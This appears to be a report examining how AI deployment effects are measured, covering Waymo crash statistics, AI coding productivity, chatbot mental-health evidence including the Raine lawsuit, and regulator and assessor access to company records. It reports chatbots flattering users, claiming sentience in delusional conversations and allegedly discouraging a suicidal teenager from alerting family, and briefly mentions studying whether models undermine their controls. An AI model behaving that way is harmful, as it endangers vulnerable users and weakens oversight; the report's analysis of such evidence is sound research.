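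The software, Transpara, has also changed since the Swedish trial, which used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older version to 87.1%. The two versions did about equally well on interval cancers. A hospital that buys the newer version will probably do at least as well as the Swedish clinics, but the trial didn't test that version.

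Even a good trial of this kind would miss a longer-term effect. Sánchez cites a study of how often doctors found precancerous growths during colonoscopies (bowel examinations) done without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% before the doctors began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared the periods before and after, so something else that changed in between may explain the drop. But if doctors do lose skill, the harm would appear only when the software was unavailable or wrong.

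### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places. This is not a randomised trial, which would have to assign human drivers to trips at random. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the number of its vehicles involved in crashes by the total miles its vehicles drove. It takes the crash data from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo also counts vehicles rather than crashes for human drivers. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A Waymo car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the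 same record as each of those drivers. Comparing the Waymo car's record with a human rate of one crash per 200 miles would make the car look twice as dangerous as a human driver.

The human benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. It then raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of these crashes go unreported to police.

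Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate for injury crashes would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag inflated is 82% lower than the human rate, with no such correction. This comparison also helps answer the objection that a driverless car has fewer people inside to injure, because Waymo's airbags inflate even when the car is empty.

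Another objection is that the human benchmark includes people who are drunk or exhausted, and people in old cars. That benchmark is right for measuring how Waymo changes safety on today's roads, but it doesn't show whether Waymo drives better than a sober, alert person in a new car. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo couldn't adjust its benchmark for time of day because its human mileage data are annual averages.

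The comparison is also per mile, so it doesn't account for the car journeys that taxis add when passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. But at these injury rates, the total number of injury crashes would rise only if Waymo drove more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced.

Until recently, Waymo's own researchers had done most of this work. A defender of the comparison, interviewed in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, conceded that it would be more credible if someone else made it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation, has since done so. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars from 2021 to 2024. The researchers judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported 22%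 of these to the police. Waymo cars without a driver were involved in 64 of those reportable crashes, over about 50 million miles of driving.

On this basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own, and this agreement is good evidence because the two teams used different criteria for which crashes to count. The rate for all reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

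IIHS is more critical of the federal data. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for its competitors. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), there is "no common yardstick" for comparing the companies' safety claims. Crash rates also leave out faults that don't cause a collision, including some that led to Waymo's pauses and recalls.

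Deaths are much harder to compare than injuries because they are rare. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* gives NHTSA's figure for 2024 as 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would involve about 3.2 deaths. NHTSA's early estimate for 2025 has about 7% fewer deaths nationally, which would lower the expected number to about three if Americans drove the same distance. This is only a rough guide, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved.

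With three deaths expected, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would still have one or none about a fifth of the time by luck. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths. "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet," Philip Koopman, a longtime researcher of self-driving safety, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. Koopman thinks getting enough data will take a billion miles. At the estimated 2025 rate, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have four or fewer less than 2% of the time. But Waymo will change its software many times before then, so the total will combine deaths from different versions.

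### More code, but few more releases

Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, but nobody has a complete record of which programmers use AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compiled a record of AI use for more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They combined Microsoft's internal records with signs of AI use in public projects, such as a configuration file that Claude Code reads.

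The researchers matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had not adopted it but had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks. The match also had to be active on the adoption date, because people often adopt tools during busy spells. The researchers used the match's data from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

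They then compared how each programmer's output had changed. Suppose an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9, which is 2.25 times as many. (A commit is a saved set of changes to the code.) The match goes from 4 to 4.4, or 1.1 times as many. The estimated effect is 2.25 − 1.1 = 1.15, an increase of 115%. The main results average such differences over weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting has passed:

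| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | +10% | +20% |

Agents that work on their own added commits equal to another 34% of a programmer's earlier output. The paper's headline figure of 180% more commits is the rounded sum of 36, 109 and 34. These estimates come from different groups of adopters, so 180% isn't the measured gain of any one group. The 30% figure for releases sums only two estimates, 10 and 20, because agents that work on their own can't publish a release.

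Activity misleads partly because AI tends to write longer code, but mostly because people still have to review, test and publish it. Demirer and colleagues describe this bottleneck with a formula. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A while people do no extra work at the next, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and σ measures how easily more code can make up for a lack of human work. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 fit the autocomplete results best, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula predicts that files would grow by a factor of 1.54, and the measured factor was 1.51.

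With these values, even an unlimited supply of code could raise output at the next stage by only 59%, because A^−3 falls to zero and leaves 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. The agents' 187% increase in files is far above that limit, which supports the conclusion that agents also help with later stages. The bottleneck may therefore ease as agents improve. The model is highly simplified, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, but it explains how a company could produce several times as much code and ship only slightly more software.

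Two checks suggest that AI caused much of the rise in activity. Programmers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, had a lasting 23% increase in commits, and those who subscribed to GitHub Pro had no lasting increase. Busy spells alone therefore probably don't explain an increase of 109%. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) also combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers and found that autocomplete increased completed tasks by 26%. The margin of error was wide, from roughly 6% to 46%, and includes the 36% estimate for commits.

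Averaging percentage gains can overstate the increase in total output. Suppose one programmer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Here, the least active quarter of programmers gained 217% from agents that worked alongside them, while the most active quarter gained 62%, so the total increase in code was probably smaller than the averages suggest.

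The figures for releases are less certain. They leave out everyone who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, which is most programmers. The study may therefore miss some of the benefit, such as a first app that someone published thanks to AI. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but hardly at all among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex. It is not possible to tell from the study whether this difference is due to the tools or to the people who chose them.

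The tools also improved during the study. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. All the adopters started by the end of that year, so the estimates provide little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Released software has no impact until somebody uses it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

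### Linking usage to outcomes

IIHS could check Waymo's safety because it was able to combine crash reports, mileage and police records. Stein and colleagues want governments to make similar links for AI in general, which they call "interconnected post-deployment monitoring". They suggest asking for data such as these:

| Type of data | Examples | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Number of users; amount of use by industry and region; time when a model was unavailable | Hosts |
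| Usage | Purpose of requests, such as CV screening or therapy; access to tools such as web browsers; anonymised chats from people who consent | Application providers |
| Incidents and impacts | Refused requests and closed accounts; reports of harm | Companies, incident reports and outside observation |

The simplest benefit would be usage figures, which incident databases lack. If a government knew how many people used each chatbot for therapy, it could at least see whether reports of harm were growing faster than use.

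Stein and colleagues also suggest comparing regions' economic outcomes with their use of AI. This has the same weakness as comparing the keen analysts with their colleagues, since regions that adopt AI early may already be richer or growing faster. Linked data would be more useful if they included dates. If a CV-ranking product reached employers in one region a year before another, researchers could check whether older applicants' chances of being hired fell in the first region during that year but not in the second. Researchers could also treat an outage as a natural experiment, measuring how much less work users finish when a model fails for a day.

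The privacy objection is strongest for chats, because most of the other items are totals that need not identify anyone. Asking for consent protects people, but those who agree to share their chats may differ from those who refuse, so the sample can be misleading.

Cost is a more general problem, because smaller companies would have to prepare the data and governments would need staff to analyse them. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be low quality. They recommend starting with a few data points and asking for more only if those prove useful. This seems sensible, because a government that collected everything at once would probably analyse little of it.

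Companies may also regard the figures as trade secrets. Competitors could learn from usage by industry where a product sells badly and where a market is still open. Publishing some of the figures might help competition, but companies will resist it. A national statistics office could collect the figures in confidence and publish only totals for a whole industry. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to provide data. However, outside researchers can't check confidential figures. A company that has to report how many accounts it closed for misuse may prefer to look for misuse less carefully.

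Governments already collect some of the data needed to measure these effects. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI, and the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. To link such sources, a government would need both sources to identify the same products, industries and periods. For driverless cars, US regulators require crash reports from every company, and could calculate comparable crash rates if they also required companies to report mileage.

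## Establishing whether a chatbot contributed to a person's harm

Lawyers and scientists distinguish general causation from specific causation. General causation is whether something can cause a kind of harm, such as whether long conversations with a chatbot can deepen delusions. Specific causation is whether it did so for a particular person. Smoking can cause lung cancer, for example, but some smokers who get lung cancer would have got it anyway. Similarly, a study of thousands of chatbot users can't show why one of them died.

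### How many users are in distress

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many users show signs of distress in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society converted the shares for suicide and psychosis into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The same calculation gives the figure for attachment:

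| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the share hadn't changed, about 1.35 million of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning each week.

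To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the warning signs, which outside clinicians reviewed, and searched real traffic for conversations that matched them. It calls the results initial estimates that may change materially. It also says it must accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it gives no error rate. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.05% of users, they would make up 400,000 of the 1.2 million people in the first row. The estimate also misses people who never tell ChatGPT how they feel.

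Even a perfect count of distressed users would not show how much of their distress ChatGPT caused. Many people were suicidal before they used a chatbot, and some turn to one for that reason. Suppose all 1.2 million flags are correct. If 1.3 million ChatGPT users would have been planning suicide that week without it, ChatGPT has reduced the number by 100,000. If only 1.1 million would have been, it has increased the number by 100,000, and OpenAI would report the same 0.15% of users in both cases.

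OpenAI estimates that recent changes to ChatGPT cut by 65% the rate at which its responses about suicide and self-harm fell short of the company's guidelines. ChatGPT's answers probably did improve, but the estimate doesn't show whether fewer people hurt themselves.

### Experiments on chatbots and wellbeing

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in how people communicated with the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and what they discussed (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot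 and compulsive use.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. It isn't clear that ChatGPT caused either change, because all nine groups used it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could be responsible.

The differences between groups were small. People who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than people who could choose their topics, but were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These estimates adjust for how long people talked, which depended on their group, so they aren't purely randomised comparisons.

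In one study, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. The analysis adjusts for how lonely they were at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

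*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with 2,028 British adults. The researchers adjusted the internal calculations of an open-weight model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional matters or politics.

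The warmer versions made people more attached, with users reporting more sadness when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100) and more interest in AI companionship. But Kirk and colleagues found no discernible difference in mental health between users of the warm and cold versions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in emotional health ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so any average effect was probably very small.

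After a month of conversations with a chatbot, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Compared with these people, the politics group had better emotional health and the emotional group had about the same, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help people rather than harmed them. The comparison with one-time users is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

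*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower feature, the tendency to affirm whatever a user believes. Its five studies had 3,075 participants in total. By the end of one three-week study, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic chatbot as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Most people preferred the sycophantic version when they had a choice, mainly because it made them feel understood.

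Chatbots can also help. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a three-week trial that, unlike the MIT study, included a group with no intervention. Depressive symptoms fell significantly in people who used either a therapy chatbot or ChatGPT, compared with that group.

These experiments are good evidence about average users over a few weeks, but they can't rule out rare, severe harm. Suppose that none of 1,000 participants in a month-long trial had a psychotic episode. The true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, because at that rate a trial of this size would record no cases about 5% of the time. Among 800 million users, that would be 2.4 million people.

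The experiments also involved little use. The heaviest user in the MIT study averaged under 28 minutes a day, while some lawsuits concern people who talked to a chatbot for hours. Researchers can't ethically assign suicidal teenagers to such heavy use for months, so evidence about the people most at risk has to come from other kinds of study.

### Surveys, patients and delusions

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports a survey of 20,847 people. The odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher among those who used AI daily. This could be because AI use makes people depressed or because depressed people use AI more. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites some evidence for the second explanation. In a large study that followed people over time, depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

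*Living with AI Companions (2026)* found that sustained use of AI companions predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. A chatbot could plausibly cause harm this way, but prediction alone doesn't establish that it did. Moving to a new city, for example, could leave someone with fewer friends, lower wellbeing and more time for an AI companion.

The review of adolescents' AI use also cites a survey of 3,466 American teenagers, in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That number is alarming even if many of them misremembered or misread a reply. Researchers could check the answers against the teenagers' chat logs.

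Chat logs have been most useful for studying delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs (2026)* analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. But the researchers chose these people because they had reported harm, and didn't compare them with people who had similar conversations and stayed well, or with people who became delusional without using a chatbot.

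*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that reports of this use can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis. A stronger study could take patients newly admitted with psychosis and similar people who were well, and compare the two groups' chat logs from the previous year. Even then, a patient's undiagnosed early illness might have increased their chatbot use.

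Some evidence suggests that chatbots can worsen delusions or suicidal thinking in some vulnerable people, but it is far from conclusive. It is plausible that a chatbot's encouragement could have this effect, since encouragement from another person can. The size of the risk is still unknown.

### What the chat log can prove in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly the previous September, mostly for schoolwork. His parents found the conversations on his devices after his death and sued OpenAI.

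A full chat log can prove what Adam and ChatGPT each wrote, and when. The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. By March, Adam was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. If these figures are right, OpenAI's systems had recorded many warning signs.

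The 1,275 mentions are harder to interpret, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

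The family's lawyer told PolitiFact that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said." According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the family's allegations, ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that "require more context". OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. The complete log should largely settle this disagreement, because readers can check when each referral to help appeared and what ChatGPT wrote next.

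The log cannot show what Adam would have done without a chatbot or with a safer one. The family claims that ChatGPT's design was defective, so the more relevant comparison is with a version that lacked the defect. Even if Adam would have been in danger without any chatbot, he might have lived if ChatGPT had consistently urged him to tell his parents.

One exchange comes close to evidence on this point. According to the complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. If the complaint quotes the exchange fairly, ChatGPT discouraged something that could have alerted his family. But the log can't show whether he would have left the sign, or whether anyone would have noticed it in time.

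The complaint also relies on timing. It alleges that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm conversations on 12 February 2025, and that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The change may have drawn him in, but his use could also have risen because his crisis was getting worse for other reasons. If the change affected many users on the same day, OpenAI could run a better test by checking its records for whether their conversations about self-harm became longer or more frequent soon after.

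### When a person was already ill

Many cases involve someone who was ill before using a chatbot. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His diagnosis makes specific causation harder to prove, because bipolar disorder can cause delusions by itself. But the diagnosis doesn't rule out that ChatGPT contributed, and an agreeable chatbot may do the most harm to people prone to delusions.

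Doctors can sometimes judge whether a chatbot contributed to a person's harm better than someone reading the chat log, because they know the patient's history. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behaviour, treatment and mental state, rather than as the primary cause of the psychosis. A chat log might not have mentioned the patient's drug use, though the clinicians' conclusion was still a judgement about one patient.

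### How a court's standard differs from a scientist's

In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, a probability above 50%. Scientists conventionally look for a result that would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. They can also call the evidence inconclusive and run another study. A court has to decide with the evidence it has, and if that evidence is evenly balanced, the plaintiff loses.

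A scientist's proof of general causation may still be too weak to prove specific causation in court. Suppose a large, well-designed study found that a certain kind of crisis affects 10 in 100,000 vulnerable teenagers without a chatbot and 15 in 100,000 with one. This would be strong evidence that chatbots can cause the crisis. But 10 of every 15 cases among users would have happened anyway, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular one is only a third. In general, if the harm is R times as common with the chatbot as without it,

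probability that the chatbot caused a given case = (R − 1) / R

This probability exceeds 50% only if the chatbot more than doubles the risk. The formula assumes that the chatbot prevented no cases and didn't hasten or worsen any that would have happened anyway. It also ignores everything known about the individual. A jury could put the probability much higher than a third if the log shows the chatbot repeatedly encouraging the harm, or lower if it shows the chatbot patiently and repeatedly advising the person to get help.

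The chatbot also doesn't have to be the only cause. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore don't defeat his parents' claim by themselves. They would help OpenAI much more if they convinced a jury that he would have died when he did even if ChatGPT had written something different.

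### The eight states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the main allegation is that OpenAI deceptively presented harmful products as safe, particularly to parents. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

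According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments make the alleged effect on trust more plausible, but they don't show what OpenAI intended. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages. Some also want limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

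In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens (2026)*, OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company." These protections may well help, but having them doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about the remaining risks.

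The states may not need to prove specific causation to get most of what they want. A consumer protection claim usually depends on whether a company's statements were misleading, so a state could win penalties without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. It would still need evidence that the risks were real, and a claim for damages might require proof that the deception led to specific losses.

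The eight suits were four days old when Bernard and Hendrix wrote on 18 October. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts were due to consider many of the same claims and could reach different conclusions. California has combined many of the private mental health suits into a single proceeding. Four more private plaintiffs sued on the same day as the states, and their lawyers expected those cases to join the California proceeding.

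A settlement could end the states' cases against OpenAI before any court rules on causation. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta, which agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety. A similar agreement could bring changes to ChatGPT years before researchers know how often it harms people.

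## How regulators, researchers and courts obtain deployment records

Adam Raine's parents could read his conversations because they were on his devices. Most outsiders have only the company's account, and even an accurate account can leave out something important. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version of the same document. There, it estimated the speed-up at just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. Nobody could have discovered this from the public version. Claims about products, such as how often ChatGPT urged Adam to seek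 help, are just as hard to check without the records.

### What European regulators can demand

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 allows the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, to test the model, with access that can include the source code. Since 2 August 2026, a provider that ignores a request or sends misleading information has risked a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may learn very little from what they receive. A company also has no reports to hand over about problems it never looked for.

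For high-risk systems, such as software sold for ranking job applicants, national authorities will be able to demand the system's automatically generated logs. Providers and deployers will have to keep any logs under their control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or later. Six months is rather short for hiring, since a rejected applicant may take longer to suspect discrimination.

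The Digital Services Act gives some outside researchers access to data from platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. Suppose a political scientist wants to study how Grok answers election questions on X. She applies to a national regulator, shows that she is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding and explains how she will protect the data. If the regulator approves, X has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the data request, but only if X doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The regulator decides whether the objection is justified.

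This is a good arrangement because the company doesn't choose its own examiners. But the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and the Act may not cover a chatbot that people use outside a designated service. Companies can also resist. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

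Anthropic and OpenAI have also voluntarily let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it gives assessors access and has them publish their conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops and office space. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture.

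OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a narrower job. Apollo Research, for example, will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, with *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describing a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. The terms differ considerably:

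| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed questions, mostly about models in training and internal use |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Access | Roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
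| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not pre-approved |
| Redaction | Preset categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential or other non-public information |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo Research and Transluce can say how they affected the conclusions |

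Two further restrictions at OpenAI could keep important findings from the public. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently, according to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo Research could report that OpenAI had declined, but would need other evidence to report that the monitor had been off.

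OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

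Anthropic's written terms look better, but the arrangement worked less well in its first major test. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact *any* non-public information, which is much broader than the preset categories. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the conclusions rest on hidden evidence, but they still have to trust METR's reading of it.

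How far to trust METR is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to the company and without any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but the objection about authority still applies, because METR depends on Anthropic's continued permission. Anthropic compares METR's researchers to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

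Some of OpenAI's assessors are more independent than others. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

Neither arrangement was designed to show how chatbots affect the public. OpenAI's assessors will study training, tests and internal use, so finding out how often ChatGPT reinforces delusions would require different records.

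### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A court can order a company to keep or hand over records against its will. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had deleted. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in September 2025.

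In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a random sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Only the publishers' lawyers and experts could read them, under a protective order. OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones, which by its figure would have been about 2,000. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

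The publishers also had good reason to want the conversations that contained none of their work. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in 2,000 conversations, how serious that is depends partly on whether there were 20,000 conversations in total or 20 million. The court also accepted that these conversations could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. If OpenAI had chosen the search terms, the publishers would again have had to trust OpenAI's account of its own system.

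Millions of people outside the dispute had no real say in it, and the court denied users' requests to intervene. Removing names also gives limited protection to someone who has described their job, illness and divorce in one conversation.

Courts can order narrower disclosure when a case concerns one person. For example, OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats but has since failed to keep them entirely sealed in court.

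### Conversations that users donate

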